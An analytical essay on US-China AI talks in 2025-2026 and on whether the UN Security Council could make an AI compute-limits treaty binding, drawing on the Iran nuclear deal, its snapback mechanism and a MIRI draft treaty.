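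South Korea convened the September 2025 debate, where many developing countries said they feared being left behind, according to the Stimson Center. At the same debate, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control" of AI. That December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece pledged in a statement to keep following the subject in the Council but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center attributes their caution to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

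On 23 September 2026 the Council heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common standards for testing models and stronger verification systems. Kratsios again opposed a global regulator and said governments should build up their own expertise and share what works. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and more cross-border cooperation. The Council has not made a binding decision on AI after any of these meetings.

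Trump's position is less clear than Kratsios's. The day before the 2026 meeting, he told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November. But he told Fox News the same day that he and Xi Jinping both wanted AI regulations for safety and would work together on reasonable ones, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. These statements are compatible if Trump mainly objects to rules that other countries write for the United States. In that case, he might prefer a Council resolution to a new UN agency, because the United States could veto any wording it disliked.

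China is friendlier to international rules than the United States, but that does not mean it would accept inspectors. In July 2026 Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither he nor Fu Cong endorsed inspection of Chinese developers, and China could support everything they asked for without letting foreigners into its laboratories. Some Chinese scientists went further in Venice in September 2024, when they joined Western colleagues in calling for research into ways of verifying AI commitments, though they were not speaking for their government. China has admitted chemical weapons inspectors under a treaty, which is probably better evidence that it might accept inspection on the right terms.

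### The talks of 2026

The two governments agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They held the first session in the United States in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it.

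On 25 September, at the end of a state visit by Xi, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. The governments described the arrangements in nearly the same words but used different names for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government on an "AI Dialogue". Each said the next exchange would take place by or in November.

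Neither side put inspection on its published agenda for that exchange. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave a more detailed list after speaking to people involved on the Chinese side. Its article, which Wallstreetcn reposted as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposed a common scale for grading risks and a bigger role for other countries. It also proposed rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it doesn't. Such rules would be the first commitments in the relationship that either government could clearly break. But a government can report only the incidents it knows about, and its rival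 would have no way to check for unreported ones.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA pointed out that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how it would work in practice. The governments planned to hold the next session of their AI dialogue on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

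A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

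An accident could change this. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government could assure the other that an AI agent's break-in to sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A phone call might not be enough, and the government whose company ran the agent might have to show its rival the training records. After that, both governments might find it easier to agree on a regular procedure for doing so.

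### How the Council makes a bargain binding

In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on terms for Syria's chemical disarmament, and the Council made them binding thirteen days later. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is a better model for AI because it was more complicated and the Council had to support it for years.

Iran negotiated the deal with Germany and the five permanent members. It accepted limits on its nuclear work and closer inspection by the IAEA, and in return the others agreed to lift sanctions. The deal was a political agreement rather than a treaty. Under its terms, it would take effect 90 days after the Council endorsed it, or earlier if the parties agreed. The Council endorsed it unanimously in Resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015, six days after the negotiators finished.

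Inspectors' access depended on what Iran had accepted. Iran agreed to apply the IAEA's stricter model agreement, and if it objected to a visit, a commission of the seven countries and the European Union could decide the matter with five of its eight votes. The three Western permanent members, Germany and the EU could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China. This process could take up to 24 days, which would be far too long for AI records.

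The Council's main contribution was to give orders to countries that had taken no part in the talks. It decided that its earlier sanctions on Iran would end once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps, and the IAEA did so in January 2016. It also required countries to get its approval before selling Iran certain nuclear equipment. A working group of the deal's participants examined each proposed sale and made a recommendation.

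The United States and China could copy this for AI chips. Their treaty would set the terms of inspection, and a Council resolution would require every country to get approval before exporting or importing more than a certain number of chips. Most of the chips come from Taiwan, which is not a UN member, but the import rule would bind the countries that buy them, which are members.

The Iran deal also shows that an endorsement can do little to hold a permanent member to its word. In May 2018, President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Critics argued that this violated Resolution 2231. The Council did nothing, and the United States, which had helped to write the rules, could have vetoed any attempt to act. Even after the withdrawal, a company in Brazil still needed the Council's approval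 to sell equipment to Iran. Iran began to exceed the limits a year after the United States withdrew.

### How snapback works

The negotiators of the Iran deal worried about cheating by Iran. If the Council lifted its sanctions and Iran then broke its promises, Russia or China could veto new ones. Snapback avoided this by making the Council vote on whether to *keep* the sanctions lifted:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is a serious failure by another participant to keep its commitments.
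2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. The resolution needs nine votes and no veto, like any other non-procedural decision.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions apply again at the end of the 30 days.

Any permanent member can therefore restore the sanctions on Iran by vetoing the resolution that would keep them lifted, and no other permanent member can veto their return.

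The United States first tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected, and the Council's president took no action. The Trump administration declared the sanctions restored a month later, but almost no other government agreed. A rule that restores sanctions automatically is of little use if the members cannot agree on who may invoke it.

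France, Germany and Britain had a better claim because they had stayed in the deal. On 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to use snapback would expire, they notified the Council that Iran was in serious breach. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, above the deal's limit of 3.67%. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained, so it would have failed even without the votes of Britain, France and the United States. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

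Russia, China and Iran denied that the sanctions had returned. They argued that the three European countries had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their promises to Iran. They later added that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, along with the remaining restrictions. The European governments replied that they had met the resolution's only condition, a notification by a participant, and that the sanctions had returned before the resolution's expiry date.

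The Europeans had the stronger reading of the text, because the Council's snapback rule did not require completing the deal's dispute procedure first. However, Russia and China could act on their own reading. Although they had given up the power to veto the sanctions' return, they could still ignore them in their own trade and veto a new panel of experts to monitor the sanctions.

### Would a permanent member accept snapback against itself?

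Snapback took away Russia's and China's power to protect Iran. Accepting such a rule against itself would be a much greater concession for the United States or China. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto over punishments for breaking atomic rules, and its reasons still apply.

The legal mechanism would be fairly simple. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member, so it would have none to restore and would have to adopt new sanctions against the United States and China, suspended from the start. If China later accused the United States of a secret training run, the Council would vote on whether to keep the sanctions against the United States suspended. China could veto that resolution, and the sanctions would take effect despite American opposition. China could also veto any American attempt to repeal the rule.

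Either government could misuse this power. Under the Iran rule, a participant needed only to believe that another had seriously failed to keep its commitments, so an accusation was enough to start the process. During a dispute over Taiwan, either one could use such a rule to put sanctions on the other. A better rule would require inspectors to confirm the violation first, but the accused government would then have a strong reason to block their findings, and the negotiators would have to decide who appoints the inspectors.

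Other countries also seem unlikely to carry out the sanctions. Most governments could stop trading with Iran at a modest cost because its economy is small, but few could afford to cut off the United States or China. A government that expected many countries to ignore the sanctions might be more willing to accept the rule, but only because the rule would have little effect.

A milder version might be acceptable, in which a finding by inspectors would automatically suspend a benefit of the agreement, such as approval to import chips. China would lose more from this than the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, so negotiators would need a different penalty for the United States. In any case, each government could already respond to cheating without a vote, by no longer observing the limits itself.

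### The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an executive council, rather than the Security Council, would govern the bargain. Its first members would be the United States and China, and while they were the only two, each could in effect veto any decision. Other countries with influence over AI development could join later, but membership would preferably stay small so that the members could change the rules quickly.

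Scher and colleagues also provide for each government to check on the other independently, presumably including by satellites and spies, so neither would have to trust the executive council or its inspectors. This is sensible, because a two-member body could easily deadlock over whether one member had cheated. The accuser would at least have its own evidence to decide whether to stay or leave.

The draft sets strict limits. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than sixteen H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

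Simple arithmetic explains why the number is so small. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would reach the level that needs approval in about a week and the banned level in about two years. A somewhat larger cluster in any country could therefore matter, and a university or a mid-sized company could afford one. Under these limits, an agreement that covered only American and Chinese developers would be badly incomplete.

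Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join. The coalition would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would press those that refused with sanctions, visa bans and controls on chip exports. As a last resort, it would disrupt dangerous projects. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and they set out a version that governments could build up in stages.

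### What a Council resolution would add

A Council resolution would be most useful against countries that refused to join. A Chapter VII decision could order them to keep to the limits on chips, report large clusters and admit the treaty's inspectors. The United States and China would both want the order, so neither would be likely to veto it to protect a holdout. Either government might shield a country like Malaysia today, but under the agreement each would want to be sure that the other was not hiding work in Malaysian data centres.

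But going through the Council would give three more governments a veto. The United States and China could sign a treaty without asking Russia, Britain or France, whereas any of those three could demand concessions in return for letting a resolution pass. France might seek an exemption for Mistral, and Russia might ask for relief from Western sanctions. A bargain that included Russia is conceivable, since Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen in November, though analysts described their declaration as vague, according to AsiaOne.

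The elected members would have demands too, since at least four of them would have to vote in favour. Developing countries that already fear being left behind would probably want more than an order to stop. The access to AI that Scher and colleagues propose for treaty members could win some of these votes, especially if the resolution guaranteed it.

A vote of this kind would make the agreement more legitimate, because other countries would at least have had a chance to change the terms. Without it, many governments would see two rivals dividing up the world's most important technology and telling everyone else to stay out. The gain would be limited, since many governments already consider the Council unfair, and some would see five privileged countries instead of two. But an order that Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia had voted for would be harder to dismiss than one from Washington and Beijing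 alone.

The resolution would also make sanctions on outsiders easier to apply. The United States and China could do great damage on their own by withholding chips and closing their markets. But smugglers can work through other countries, and some, such as Singapore, normally impose sanctions only when the Council orders them. The resolution would oblige their banks, ports and customs officers to help. It could also authorise force against a country that continued with a forbidden project. Without that authority, bombing a data centre would break the Charter's ban on the use of force unless it counted as self-defence.

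The drafters would have to plan for the agreement's collapse. If the United States withdrew, as it did from the Iran deal, other countries could still be under orders to limit their AI while American companies trained theirs without limits. China could veto the repeal of those orders if it benefited from them. A fair resolution would therefore end other countries' duties automatically if either the United States or China left the treaty. That condition would weaken the resolution, but many elected members would be unwise to vote for one without it.

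### If one of the leaders cheated

Suppose treaty inspectors find a hidden data centre in western China with 50,000 undeclared chips. China says the site belongs to the army and was never covered by the treaty. The two members of the treaty's executive council disagree, so the United States takes the case to the Security Council, where China vetoes the resolution. The United States would likewise veto a resolution about a hidden site in Nevada.

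The Council could still make the dispute public. The inspectors could present their findings there, as UNMOVIC did before the invasion of Iraq, and China would have to explain itself to countries that had accepted limits because China had. Some of those countries might then stop complying, which would hurt China if it valued the agreement.

The United States would decide by itself how to respond. Without a Council resolution, it could restrict trade, resume its own training runs or threaten to leave the treaty unless China opened the site. China would know this when it decided whether to build the data centre.
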